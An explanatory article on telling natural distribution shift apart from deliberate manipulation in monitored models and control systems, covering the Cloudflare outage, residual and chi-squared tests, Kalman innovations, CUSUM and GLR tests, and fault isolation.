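# Telling natural distribution shift from deliberate manipulation when monitoring deployed models

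## Natural shift, deliberate manipulation and what a monitor can observe

Model monitoring means checking whether a machine learning model's inputs and decisions after release still resemble those on which its builders tested it. Banks monitor their fraud classifiers this way, online platforms their content filters, and developers of large language models the classifiers that screen users' requests. Distribution shift is a change between the data used to calibrate a model or its monitor and the data that now arrive. The shift is natural if nobody produced it to affect the model or the monitor, and it is manipulation if someone chose the inputs or measurements to change the output of either. A monitor often detects a change before anyone knows which kind it is. Research on telling them apart has developed in control engineering, power grid security and machine learning.

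### One alarm and its possible causes

Suppose a bank's fraud classifier normally holds back one card payment in 200, and one day it holds back one in 50. The bank's dashboard could show the same curve for three different causes. Customers' behavior may have changed, for instance because tickets for a large concert went on sale and thousands of people made a kind of purchase they rarely make. Someone may be manipulating the inputs, for instance a gang that floods the classifier with odd-looking payments in the hope that the bank will loosen its settings before the real theft begins. Or the monitoring itself may be broken, for instance because a database job failed and filled the account-age field with zeros, making every account look new.

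Real incidents can be just as ambiguous. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) described its outage of 18 November 2025, which began in a machine learning system. The model gives every request crossing the company's network a "bot score", which customers use to decide which automated visitors to block. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that builds the model's list of input features then began to return duplicates, the list exceeded a fixed limit of 200 entries, and the bot-scoring module failed. On the newer of the company's two proxy systems, users got error pages. On the older one, requests went through but all received a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked legitimate traffic on a large scale.

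A bad feature list caused Cloudflare's outage, but staff at first suspected a denial-of-service attack, meaning a flood of traffic from many machines at once. A job rebuilt the list every five minutes, and only the updated part of the database produced a bad one, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, which is strange behaviour for an internal error. The company's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, and there had been a recent run of very large attacks. Each of these clues fitted an attack better than a routine fault. For about an hour and a half the team tried measures such as traffic manipulation and account limits on one of the failing services. Traffic was largely back to normal at 14:30, after engineers had restored an old feature list.

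Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants found shifts easy to detect but hard to interpret in routine monitoring. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one of them said of the metrics. Corrupted or missing data were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions, so it is sensible to suspect a broken pipeline first in commercial practice, but this finding doesn't show how often anyone attacks these systems.

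### The cost of mistaking one cause for another

The cause of a shift matters because retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for natural shift, carries out the attack if an attacker supplied that data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe false data that imitate a real change so that the model adapts to them, and judge that existing drift detectors cannot tell the two apart. Retraining can also backfire when the shift is natural. A participant in the focus groups described a model that adapted to a passing event and then performed worse once the event was over.

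Blocking unusual inputs is a reasonable response to an attack, but during a natural shift it blocks legitimate customers whose habits have changed, such as someone who has just moved abroad. Repair is the response to a fault, and it achieves nothing if the data are accurate and the customers really have changed.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) quantify one such confusion, using the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening activity drops, users may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, a join, the database step that matches users to their listening records, may have failed and written zeros, in which case users' plans to stay or leave haven't changed. They simulated the first case by over-representing inactive users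 and the second by setting activity to zero for a random half of the records.

They then used two standard methods to estimate the model's performance without waiting to see who left. Importance weighting assumes the population has changed and gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes only the way data is recorded has changed, so it matches each current record to a past one and uses the past record's outcome. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classifier accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

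| What had changed | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming a changed population (importance weighting) | Assuming changed recording (optimal transport) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both together | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, but did worse than ignoring the shift when the assumption was wrong. Both methods also did worse than ignoring the shift when the two changes happened together. The faults were simulated and no attacker took part, so the figures measure only the effect of confusing natural shift with a broken pipeline. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, a 2023 paper on computer-controlled machinery, similarly warns that plant operators who mistake a fault for an attack, or the reverse, may choose a remedy that causes severe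 disruption.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of attack

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the data has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the two kinds that researchers most often assume. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label does not. For example, a bank may see more foreign purchases in December, each as likely to be fraudulent as a similar purchase in June. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same, as when fraud doubles but fraudulent payments look as they always did. The relation between input and label can also change, as when a burst of tiny payments at night used to mean a stolen card but now mostly means a popular new game.

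Terminology for this third kind varies. Some writers reserve "concept drift" for it. In research on data streams, where examples arrive continuously, "concept drift" covers any change in the distribution over time, and Korycki and Krawczyk call the third kind "real" drift and a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift.

Security researchers sort attacks by where they enter the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A thief creates one by reducing a purchase to just under the amount that triggers a check. Poisoning interferes with a model while it learns. For example, a thief might make small, strange payments for months and never dispute them, so that the bank's next training set labels the pattern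 as honest. An adaptive attacker knows about the monitor and plans around it, for instance by spreading thefts over enough days that the daily figures barely change.

A manipulation can take the form of any of the three shifts. For example, thieves who learn to copy honest customers change the relation between input and label, just as a new game does. Whether a shift counts as natural or as manipulation does not depend on whether the people causing it are honest. A crime wave by thieves who have never thought about the classifier is natural shift in the sense used here, while an honest customer who splits a payment in two because the classifier declined the full amount is manipulating it.

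When a monitor raises an alarm, its operator does not yet know whether the shift is natural or deliberate, and so does not know whether to turn to research on drift or research on adversarial attacks. Each field has mostly assumed its own answer. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, observe that most methods for drift treat it as a benign change that an updated model will fix. The NIST taxonomy excludes failures that arise without an adversary.

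### Detection, isolation and attribution

It helps to split the operator's problem into three tasks. Detection is establishing that something has changed, and isolation is finding which component, data source or group of users the change is in. Control engineers have long distinguished these two tasks, and Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, defines them the same way for faults, which in this tradition are unexpected events such as component failures. The third task, attribution, is determining whether someone intended the change, and Varga does not list it.

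Machine learning engineers use "attribution" more loosely, for any tracing of a shift to its source. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a procedure, based on a diagram of what causes what in the system and its surroundings. Engineers first ask which subsystem the shift comes from, and so which team should deal with it. Next they look inside that subsystem for a stale table, a code change or a bad setting. If they trace the shift to the point where data enter from outside, they ask whether a known external event, such as a service outage, explains it. If no known factor does, they conclude "cannot determine", since the cause may be an undiscovered internal fault or an unmeasured outside influence.

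The proposal has no separate branch for an attacker. Fake user activity enters the system the same way as real activity, without any setting changing or job failing. The search would therefore reach the outer edge of the system and end at "cannot determine" or, worse, attribute the change to a real event that happened in the same week. Good isolation can rule out the pipeline as the cause, but it cannot by itself establish whether the change outside the pipeline was deliberate.

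This limit exists because intent is a fact about a person, and people with different intentions can leave identical records. Ten thousand new accounts that post the same phrase in an hour may belong to fans of a winning football team or to one man with a script. If the logged data are the same in both cases, any calculation on them will give the same result.

Data can show the marks that deliberate manipulation tends to leave. Sethi and Kantardzic list several for attacks on classifiers. The change affects only the malicious class, depends on the classifier in use because the attacker has studied it first, and lowers that classifier's performance. A cluster of new inputs just on the permitted side of a decision boundary is therefore suspicious, especially if someone has been sending probing requests. The strength of such evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable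 the evidence is under manipulation than under an innocent explanation. Customers who retry declined payments also gather near the boundary, for example, which lowers the ratio. A patient attacker can also remove the marks. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attackers who know enough about the training data to mimic benign samples perfectly. Retraining on the existing features then cannot separate the classes, so the defender has to find new features.

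The damage a shift does is also a poor guide to whether it was deliberate, because an accident can ruin a model and a clumsy attack may have no effect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 paper on monitoring with few labels, counts a shift as harmful when it degrades the model's performance excessively, whatever the cause. Rabanser and colleagues likewise call shifts "benign" or "malignant" according to their effect on accuracy. Loss of performance is the right test for deciding whether to intervene at all.

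Better evidence of intent usually comes from outside the monitored data. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements* (2026), which covers small energy installations connected to a network, finds that earlier attempts to separate faults from attacks fell short because they relied on physical laws and measurements alone. It adds computer logs and tests the combination on five cases that include false data, ordinary faults and memory corruption attacks. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the reasoning also applies to other systems, since records such as a login from an unknown machine can help show intent where a physical measurement such as voltage does not.

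### Residuals, thresholds and false alarms

Detection requires an expectation to compare the data with. The residual is the difference between what an instrument measured and what a model of the system predicts it should have measured. If a room's heating and the weather outside imply 21 degrees and the thermometer reads 24, the residual is three degrees. The same applies to classifiers. One e-commerce team in the focus groups expected its model to give a positive answer in about 5% of cases, and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with either the population or the model. The residual would be 15 percentage points, but its size doesn't show which of the two caused it.

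Small residuals occur all the time because measurements are noisy and no model is exact. Engineers therefore set a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds it. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless case, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger one. A missed detection is a real change that stays under the threshold. For a given monitor and amount of data, a higher threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed detections.

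This trade-off is harsher than it looks because attacks are rare. A monitor that runs once an hour with a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 88 false alarms a year. If four attacks occur in that year and the monitor catches them all, about one alarm in 23 comes from an attack. Teams in the focus groups complained that broad monitoring produced many false positives. One team had learned to act only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of the model's predictions.

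Thresholds also work differently against deliberate manipulation than against accidental shift. Whether an accidental shift goes unnoticed depends on its size and on chance, and engineers can estimate the odds from past data. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it or make a change that the monitor does not measure. Rabanser and colleagues test several methods that compress each image to a handful of numbers before comparing old data with new, and they acknowledge that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves those numbers unchanged. They suspect that such shifts hardly ever arise without an adversary, and they do not offer the methods as a defence against one.

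## Residual and innovation tests: detecting that expectations no longer fit

To set a threshold on a residual, engineers need to know how large the residual gets when nothing is wrong. They can calculate this if they have a model of the system and its instrument noise. The simplest tests compare readings taken at the same moment. Others follow a system over time, and some of these add up evidence of a change too small to notice in any single reading.

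### Readings from a single moment

The control center of an electricity grid receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters, all of them slightly inaccurate. State estimation is the calculation that turns the readings into a best guess at the state of the grid, meaning the voltage angles and other unknowns that determine the power flows. Staff use the result to plan for trouble, for example by raising the output of one generator in case another breaks down. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the usual method, which starts from this equation:

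z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H gives the readings perfect meters would produce for any state. A grid's true equations are nonlinear, but engineers sometimes use this linear approximation because the full version is slow to solve and does not always converge.

The weighted least-squares estimate, written x̂, is the state that comes closest to explaining the readings. It minimizes the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted readings, after dividing each square by the variance of that meter's error. The solution is:

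x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are one divided by each meter's error variance, so a meter whose typical error is twice as large gets a quarter of the weight. The residual is z − Hx̂, the actual readings minus the readings implied by the estimated state.

To test the residual, engineers divide each entry by the standard deviation of the corresponding meter's error, square the results and add them up. If the model is right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of m − n squared independent standard normal variables. Fitting n unknowns to m readings removes n degrees of freedom. Engineers set the threshold so that noise alone would exceed it in a chosen share of cases, often 5%.

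Suppose three meters measure the same voltage, each with a typical error of one unit. The least-squares estimate is the plain average. Readings of 16, 10 and 10 give an estimate of 12 and residuals of 4, −2 and −2, whose squares add to 24. With three readings and one unknown, there are two degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 5.99, so the test raises an alarm. Noise alone would produce a sum this large about six times in a million.

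If the true voltage is 10, the first meter reads 6 units high and has pulled the estimate up by 2. Its residual is therefore smaller than its error, and the two accurate meters also have nonzero residuals. The residuals would be the same if the true voltage were 16 and the other two meters read 6 units low. An equal error on all three meters would not show in the residuals, and false data attacks on power grids exploit this weakness.

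The test depends on redundancy, because with a single meter the estimate would always equal the reading and the residual would always be zero. Even with redundancy, an error has to be fairly large for the test to detect it reliably. If the other errors are zero, an error of three units on one of the three meters brings the sum just to the threshold. With ordinary noise, the test catches an error of that size only a little more than half the time.

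This problem is worse in large systems. A standard test grid with 300 buses (the junctions where lines meet) has 1,122 meters and about 300 unknown voltage angles, which leaves about 820 degrees of freedom. Noise alone produces a sum of about 820, and the 5% threshold is about 890. A single faulty meter would need an error of more than eight standard deviations to raise the sum by the 70 needed to reach the threshold. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing the largest normalized residual instead of the total, as Liu and colleagues also mention.

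The false-alarm rate also depends on estimating the noise correctly. If the three meters in the example have a typical error of 1.5 units instead of the one unit the engineers assumed, every squared residual is on average 2.25 times as large, and a test designed to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases does so in 26%. The extra alarms occur because the engineers underestimated the noise, not because the voltage or any particular meter changed.

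### Forecasts one step ahead

Most monitored systems change over time, and their past helps to predict their next reading. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between forecasting a system's state and correcting the forecast. It needs a matrix F that describes how the state moves in one step, the variance Q of random disturbances to the system, and the variance R of the measurement noise. The filter repeats four steps:

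1. Forecast the state from the last estimate, adding the effect Bu of any known control input: x̂⁻ = Fx̂ + Bu.
2. Forecast the uncertainty of that state from the last uncertainty P: P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q.
3. Subtract the forecast reading from the actual one to get the innovation, ν = z − Hx̂⁻, and calculate the covariance it should have, S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R.
4. Correct the forecast by a fraction of the innovation: x̂ = x̂⁻ + Kν, where K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹. The uncertainty falls to P = P⁻ − KHP⁻.

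For example, suppose the temperature of a cold store wanders a little from one hour to the next, with Q = 0.5, and the thermometer's noise has variance R = 1. The last estimate was 5 degrees with variance 0.5. The forecast is also 5 degrees, but with variance 1, so S is 2. If the thermometer reads 8 degrees, the innovation is 3 degrees. The gain K is one half, so the estimate rises to 6.5 degrees and its variance returns to 0.5.

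The dynamic counterpart of the chi-squared test uses the normalized innovation squared, νᵀS⁻¹ν. If the model is right, this follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each reading in a step. In the cold store it is 9 / 2 = 4.5, above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one reading.

The alarm may stop even if the fault persists. Suppose the thermometer starts reading 3 degrees too high while the real temperature stays at 5. Ignoring noise, the innovations are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, because each correction moves the estimate halfway toward the false reading. Only the first exceeds the threshold. After a few hours the filter forecasts the faulty readings accurately, but its temperature estimate is about 3 degrees too high.

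Innovations carry information in their order as well as their size. Willsky's *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (1984) explains that a filter with a correct model produces white innovations, which average zero and are uncorrelated from one step to the next. If they averaged one degree, adding one degree to every forecast would improve it. If a positive innovation tended to follow another positive one, the filter could use the last innovation to improve its next forecast.

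Engineers test for whiteness by calculating the correlation between innovations separated by a given number of steps, called the lag. For N innovations from a correct model, the correlation at any one lag should fall within about ±1.96/√N 95% of the time. With 400 innovations, the limits are ±0.098. Anyone who checks 20 lags should expect about one correlation to fall outside the limits by chance.

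The whiteness test can find errors that the chi-squared test misses. Suppose the cold store's temperature is constant but the filter assumes it wanders, so the filter overcorrects after every reading. The innovations are then smaller than the model predicts, and the 5% chi-squared test raises an alarm only about 1.6% of the time, which makes the system look healthier than normal. But each overcorrection causes an opposite error in the next forecast, so neighboring innovations have a correlation of −0.25, far outside the whiteness test's limits for 400 readings.

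The same sensitivity is a drawback when engineers deliberately use a simplified model. Many filters leave out part of a system to save computing time, and their innovations are correlated even when every component works. A failed whiteness test may then reflect the simplification rather than a fault.

Willsky credits Mehra and Peschon's *An Innovations Approach to Fault Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1971) with proposing chi-squared and whiteness tests on the innovations of a Kalman filter. His survey, *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975, published in *Automatica* in 1976), describes such tests as one of several approaches, which also include filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures.

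### Small changes that persist

Tests that look at one step at a time are weak at detecting slow or slight changes. Basseville and Nikiforov write in *Detection of Abrupt Changes* (1993) that the main problem in most applications is detecting small changes. Their example is an aircraft's navigation system, which adds up sensor readings to calculate the plane's position, so a slight sensor error can grow into a serious position error.

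The bank from the previous section shows the difficulty. Its fraud classifier normally holds back about 50 of 10,000 payments a day, with a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose the average number held back rises by half a standard deviation, or three to four payments a day. A two-sided 5% test on each day's count would then raise an alarm on about 8% of days, compared with false alarms on 5% of days before the rise. The bank would hardly notice the difference.

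The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence. The bank converts each day's count into a deviation y from the expected value, in standard deviations, and keeps a running total C:

C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

It raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted every day so that the total drifts downward while nothing is wrong. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the response to a later change. As Bourazas explains in the lecture course *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best allowance is half the shift the user wants to detect. For a shift of half a standard deviation, k is 0.25, so on average the total falls by 0.25 a day before the shift and rises by 0.25 a day after it.

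A formula by the statistician David Siegmund approximates the average number of steps until an alarm:

(exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k², where b = h + 1.166

With k = 0.25 and h = 5, the formula gives a false alarm about every 142 steps. Subtracting the size of the shift from k gives −0.25 here, and using that value in place of k gives a delay of about 17 steps after the shift. The table compares the average number of steps until an alarm for this CUSUM and for single-step tests.

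| Test | No shift | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, two-sided, 5% | 20 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Single-step, one-sided, with as few false alarms as the CUSUM | 142 | 40 | 1.4 |
| One-sided CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 5 | 142 | 17 | 2.4 |

At the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM detects the small shift more than twice as fast but the large one more slowly, so many users run both kinds of test together. A one-sided CUSUM detects only increases. Adding a second one for decreases halves the time between false alarms, to about 71 steps.

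*Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes the field's general aim as detecting a change in a process from as few observations as possible, at a tolerable risk of a false alarm. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that no other test with the same average time between false alarms detects a shift of the target size faster than the CUSUM.

The CUSUM does so well because it is a likelihood ratio test. Each day's step is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable that day's count is with the shift than without it. The bank's threshold of 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12, so the alarm is raised once the counts since the last reset are about 12 times as probable with a half-standard-deviation rise as with no rise. The test does not distinguish an attack from a busy shopping season. To compare those two explanations, the bank would need a separate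 model of how each affects the counts.

These figures assume that successive values are independent, which daily payment counts often are not. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 steps raises one every 38 steps if each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to fit a model of the correlation and run the CUSUM on the forecast errors, which are approximately independent while that model holds. It is therefore sensible to run a whiteness test on those errors before relying on the CUSUM's false-alarm rate.

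### Changes of unknown size and starting time

A CUSUM needs to be given the size of change to look for, and it treats the change as a constant shift. In a dynamic system, a fault can produce innovations that grow, level off or fade. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test handles these cases by estimating the size and starting time of a change from the data. *The CUSUM algorithm* (2014) traces the first GLR algorithm for change detection to a 1971 paper by Gary Lorden. Willsky and Jones combined the GLR test with the Kalman filter to detect jumps of unknown size at unknown times in a system's state, in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps* (1976).

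In the version that Willsky describes, engineers first list the types of change they want to detect, such as a sensor bias or a sudden disturbance. For each type and each possible starting time, they calculate its signature ρ, the series of innovations that a change of size one would add. For a system with one reading per step, the test then computes two sums over the steps since the supposed start:

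d = Σ ρν / S and a = Σ ρ² / S

For each possible type of change and starting time, d measures how closely the actual innovations match the change's signature, and a measures how much information the innovations could contain about the change. The best estimate of the change's size is d / a, and the test statistic is d² / a, which is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at that size. The test selects the type and starting time with the largest statistic and raises an alarm if that statistic exceeds the threshold.

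If a change adds a constant amount to innovations with variance one, a is the number of steps. For example, 36 innovations that average 0.5 give d = 18 and a = 36, so the estimated size is 0.5 and the statistic is 9. For a starting time fixed in advance, noise alone would push the statistic above 9 in about 0.3% of cases. Given enough time, the test can detect a constant shift of any size.

It cannot do so if the effect fades. In the cold store, a thermometer bias of one degree adds 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on to the innovations. The sum a starts at 0.5 and never exceeds two thirds, so three quarters of the information about the bias comes from the first reading. A bias of half a degree raises the expected statistic only from 1 to about 1.17, however long engineers wait. A CUSUM finds such a bias in 17 steps only if the bias continues to affect the innovations.

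This also happens in other systems. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a report to NASA on their 1975 work, Bueno, Chow and colleagues showed that the information about a one-off jump in the state converges to a finite limit if the system and its filter are stable. They also simulated sensor biases in a simple model of the F-8 jet. A permanent bias in the pitch-rate sensor had a lasting effect on the innovations, but the effect of an equally permanent bias in the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, faded to almost nothing.

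The number of possible starting times to search grows with every step, so engineers usually consider only a sliding window of recent ones. Even then, each additional starting time is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. At their lowest threshold, Bueno and colleagues calculated a false-alarm probability of 8% for any single starting time, but in simulations without faults, their detectors were above the threshold at about half to three quarters of all time steps.

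Many of those alarms came in bursts, because one noisy reading could set off several. Counting each burst once, the rate was 10% to 15%, though this is based on only two short runs per detector. One remedy is a persistence rule, which requires the statistic to stay above the threshold for some time before anyone acts. This removes many false alarms caused by isolated noise, but it also delays the response to a real fault and can miss one whose effect fades quickly.

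### Size, onset and persistence as clues to the cause

An alarm from any of these tests is evidence that the model is failing to predict the data. The system may have changed, an instrument may have failed, or the model may have been wrong from the start. The tests also do not distinguish accidents from deliberate actions. Willsky and Jones propose the same mathematical model for systems whose components may fail and for tracking vehicles that may maneuver abruptly. A pilot's deliberate turn to avoid a missile and a jammed control surface both appear as a jump in the state.

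Hajiyev and Caliskan, in *Sensor/actuator fault diagnosis based on statistical analysis of innovation sequence*, found a similar ambiguity in aircraft. With an ordinary Kalman filter, faults in sensors and faults in actuators, the devices that move control surfaces, both changed the test statistics, so a change alone did not show which kind of fault had occurred.

The size of a change is sometimes a useful clue, such as when the recorded age of every account drops to zero at once. But the estimated size is reliable only if the test assumes the right type of change. Willsky reports that a test built to find a constant sensor bias also worked very well at detecting changes in sensitivity, which made sensors exaggerate or understate every reading. The alarm was right, but the test estimated a bias that didn't exist. Similarly, a CUSUM for upward shifts can raise an alarm when the average hasn't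 risen, which could lead an engineer to look for the wrong cause. In an example from Bourazas, the alarm comes after about 56 steps when the average rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, but after only about 15 steps when the average stays the same and the standard deviation doubles.

Onset is often more informative because engineers can compare it with a record of events, such as the database change that preceded Cloudflare's outage. But tests for small changes estimate the onset imprecisely. With a CUSUM, the estimated onset is usually the step after the total was last at zero. Bourazas simulates 20 samples with a small upward shift beginning at the eleventh. The CUSUM raises an alarm quickly, at the thirteenth, but its total was last at zero at the seventh, so the estimated onset is the eighth. If these were daily figures and the bank had updated its software on day eight, the update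 would look like the cause of a change that began three days later. Even an exact match in time may be a coincidence, and an attacker can choose to start on the day of a software update.

How long the innovations are affected helps to separate a passing disturbance from a lasting one, provided that the effect lasts as long as its cause. In the F-8 simulations, the angle-of-attack sensor stayed biased after the evidence of its bias had faded. A brief disturbance can also affect the innovations for many steps if the system responds slowly. Bueno and colleagues found that the effects of a one-off jump in the aircraft's state lasted longer than those of a one-off jump in a sensor, because the aircraft's motion carried them forward.

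In the cold store, different causes can produce the same three clues. If the door is left open and the temperature rises by 3 degrees and stays there, the thermometer gives the same readings as one that reads 3 degrees too high in a store that is still cold. A second thermometer would help to tell the two causes apart, because it would register the warmer air but would not be affected by a fault in the first.

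## Fault isolation: inferring a cause from the pattern of residuals

With two thermometers and a forecast, the cold store's operators can calculate three residuals instead of one. The difference between thermometers A and B does not depend on the real temperature. If the forecast of 5 degrees comes only from the outside temperature and the power of the cooling unit, the difference between A and the forecast does not depend on B, and the difference between B and the forecast does not depend on A. Each cause therefore changes two residuals and leaves the third at zero, apart from noise.

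| Cause | A minus B | A minus forecast | B minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 3 degrees too high | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B reads 3 degrees too high | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Open door warms the store by 3 degrees | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Engineers call such a pattern the fault's signature, and often record only whether each residual exceeds its threshold. Gertler and Staroswiecki explain in *Structured Fault Diagnosis in Mildly Nonlinear Systems* (2002) that one residual may be enough to detect any fault in a system, but isolating faults takes a set of residuals, each sensitive to some faults and not others.

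The two forecast residuals alone could distinguish these three causes, but a missed alarm on one of those residuals would make an open door look like a faulty thermometer. With all three residuals, any two signatures differ in two places. A single missed alarm then produces a pattern that matches no cause, so the operators know to wait for more data.

The table assumes that only one thing goes wrong at a time. If the door is open and A also reads 3 degrees too low, A shows 5 degrees and B shows 8. The residuals are −3, 0 and 3, exactly as if B were faulty and the store were cold.

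### Parity relations

In a dynamic system, engineers can also compare readings from different times. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky (1984) divided fault diagnosis into generating residuals and making decisions from them. They based the residuals on parity relations, which are equations between sensor readings and control inputs that hold, apart from noise, as long as every component involved works. These equations contain no unknown state variables, so engineers can check them directly.

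For example, a vehicle's speed v at the next step should equal its current speed plus its acceleration a times the length of the step, T. If the vehicle has a speed sensor and an accelerometer, this gives the residual:

r(k+1) = v(k+1) − v(k) − T·a(k)

Chow's 1981 MIT doctoral thesis, *A failure detection system design methodology*, shows that a fault's visibility depends on how engineers use the relation between sensor readings. They can compare the change between two consecutive speed readings with the change expected from the accelerometer. If the speed sensor suddenly starts reading 2 meters per second too high, this residual is 2 for one step and then returns to zero, because both speed readings now contain the same error. Engineers can instead start from a known speed, add up the changes expected from the accelerometer, and compare the total with the speed sensor. That residual stays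 at 2, but the accelerometer's noise accumulates in it.

To make a residual ignore a particular fault, engineers choose its weights accordingly. In the version that Gertler and Staroswiecki give, they collect the readings from several consecutive steps and subtract the known effect of the control inputs. What remains is:

E = Jx + Λp

Here x is the unknown state at the start of the period, p lists the faults and disturbances at each step, and J and Λ are known matrices. The residual is wE, a weighted sum of the entries of E. If wJ = 0, the residual doesn't depend on x. If w is also orthogonal to the columns of Λ that belong to a given fault, the residual doesn't depend on that fault either.

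The number of sensors limits how many faults a residual can be insensitive to while still detecting others. With n state variables, m sensors (no more than n) and ρ faults that must not affect the residual, the readings must go back at least (n − m + 1) / (m − ρ) steps. For four state variables and two sensors, they must go back at least two steps if ρ is 0 and three if ρ is 1. If ρ is 2, no residual can detect the other faults. No choice of weights can separate two faults whose effects are proportional to each other.

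Chow describes a voting scheme for interpreting the results. Every component must appear in at least one parity relation and be absent from at least one other. If a single component fails, engineers can rule out every component that appears in a relation that still holds, and the failed component is the one that appears in all the violated relations.

This inference can fail if it is made before all the affected residuals have responded. In one of Chow's examples, a system has two sensors and an actuator. One parity relation contains both sensors, and another contains the second sensor and the actuator. A fault in the second sensor should violate both relations, but it violates the one with the actuator one step earlier. At that moment the pattern matches an actuator fault, so anyone who made a diagnosis from these two relations would replace a working actuator.

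### Observers and directions

An observer, such as the Kalman filter, is an algorithm that runs a model of the system alongside the real one and uses the sensor readings to keep the model's state close to the system's. Engineers can run a bank of observers, each leaving out a different sensor. If one sensor fails, the observer that leaves it out still predicts the other readings well, while the other observers' residuals grow. Gertler and Staroswiecki credit Paul Frank and his coworkers with extensive work on observers for diagnosis. *Fault diagnosis in dynamic systems using analytical and knowledge-based redundancy* (Frank, 1990) surveys the field.

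An unknown-input observer extends the idea to influences that nobody measures, such as wind on an aircraft. Its designers do not need to know how strong the influence is, only which state variables it pushes and in what proportion. Suppose the system follows these equations, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x, u is the control input and y is the list of readings:

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ed and y = Cx

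The unknown influence is d, and E describes its direction. The observer calculates an internal variable z and an estimate x̂ of the state:

ż = Fz + TBu + Ky and x̂ = z + Hy

The designers choose H so that the matrix T = I − HC satisfies TE = 0, which removes the direction E. They then choose a matrix K₁ and set F = TA − K₁C and K = K₁ + FH. The estimation error e = x − x̂ then follows ė = Fe. This equation doesn't contain the influence d, so if F is stable, the error shrinks to zero however strong the wind is.

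A suitable H exists only if CE has the same rank as E, which means the sensors must respond directly to each independent unknown influence. The method also weakens security, because an attack that pushes the system in the direction E disappears from the residual along with the effect of the wind.

Engineers can also keep all the residuals and look at which direction a fault moves them. Hu and Gertler's *Design of Directional Residuals for Optimal Testability* (2002) gives an example with four sensors and three possible faults. One fault moves the first two residuals in the direction (1, 3), another moves them in the direction (4, 1), and the noise forms a tilted ellipse. Hu and Gertler transform the residuals so that each fault moves them along its own axis and the noise is equally strong in every direction.

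Small faults remain hard to tell apart even after the transformation. A fault of size one shifts its own residual by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, and noise alone would make a given other residual larger than this one about a quarter of the time. For a fault three times as large, this happens only about once in 600 cases. The method does not always have a solution, and for a system with m sensors it can handle at most (2m + 1) / 3 faults.

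### Removing the worst meter

Power grid operators commonly isolate a bad meter by finding the largest normalized residual. They divide each residual by the standard deviation it should have when all meters work. This is smaller than the meter's own typical error because the estimate is partly fitted to that meter's reading. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, often 3, they discard that meter and estimate the state again.

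In the earlier example, three meters read 16, 10 and 10, which gave residuals of 4, −2 and −2. Each residual should have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the normalized residuals are 4.9, −2.4 and −2.4. After the operators discard the first meter, the estimate falls from 12 to 10, which matches the other two readings.

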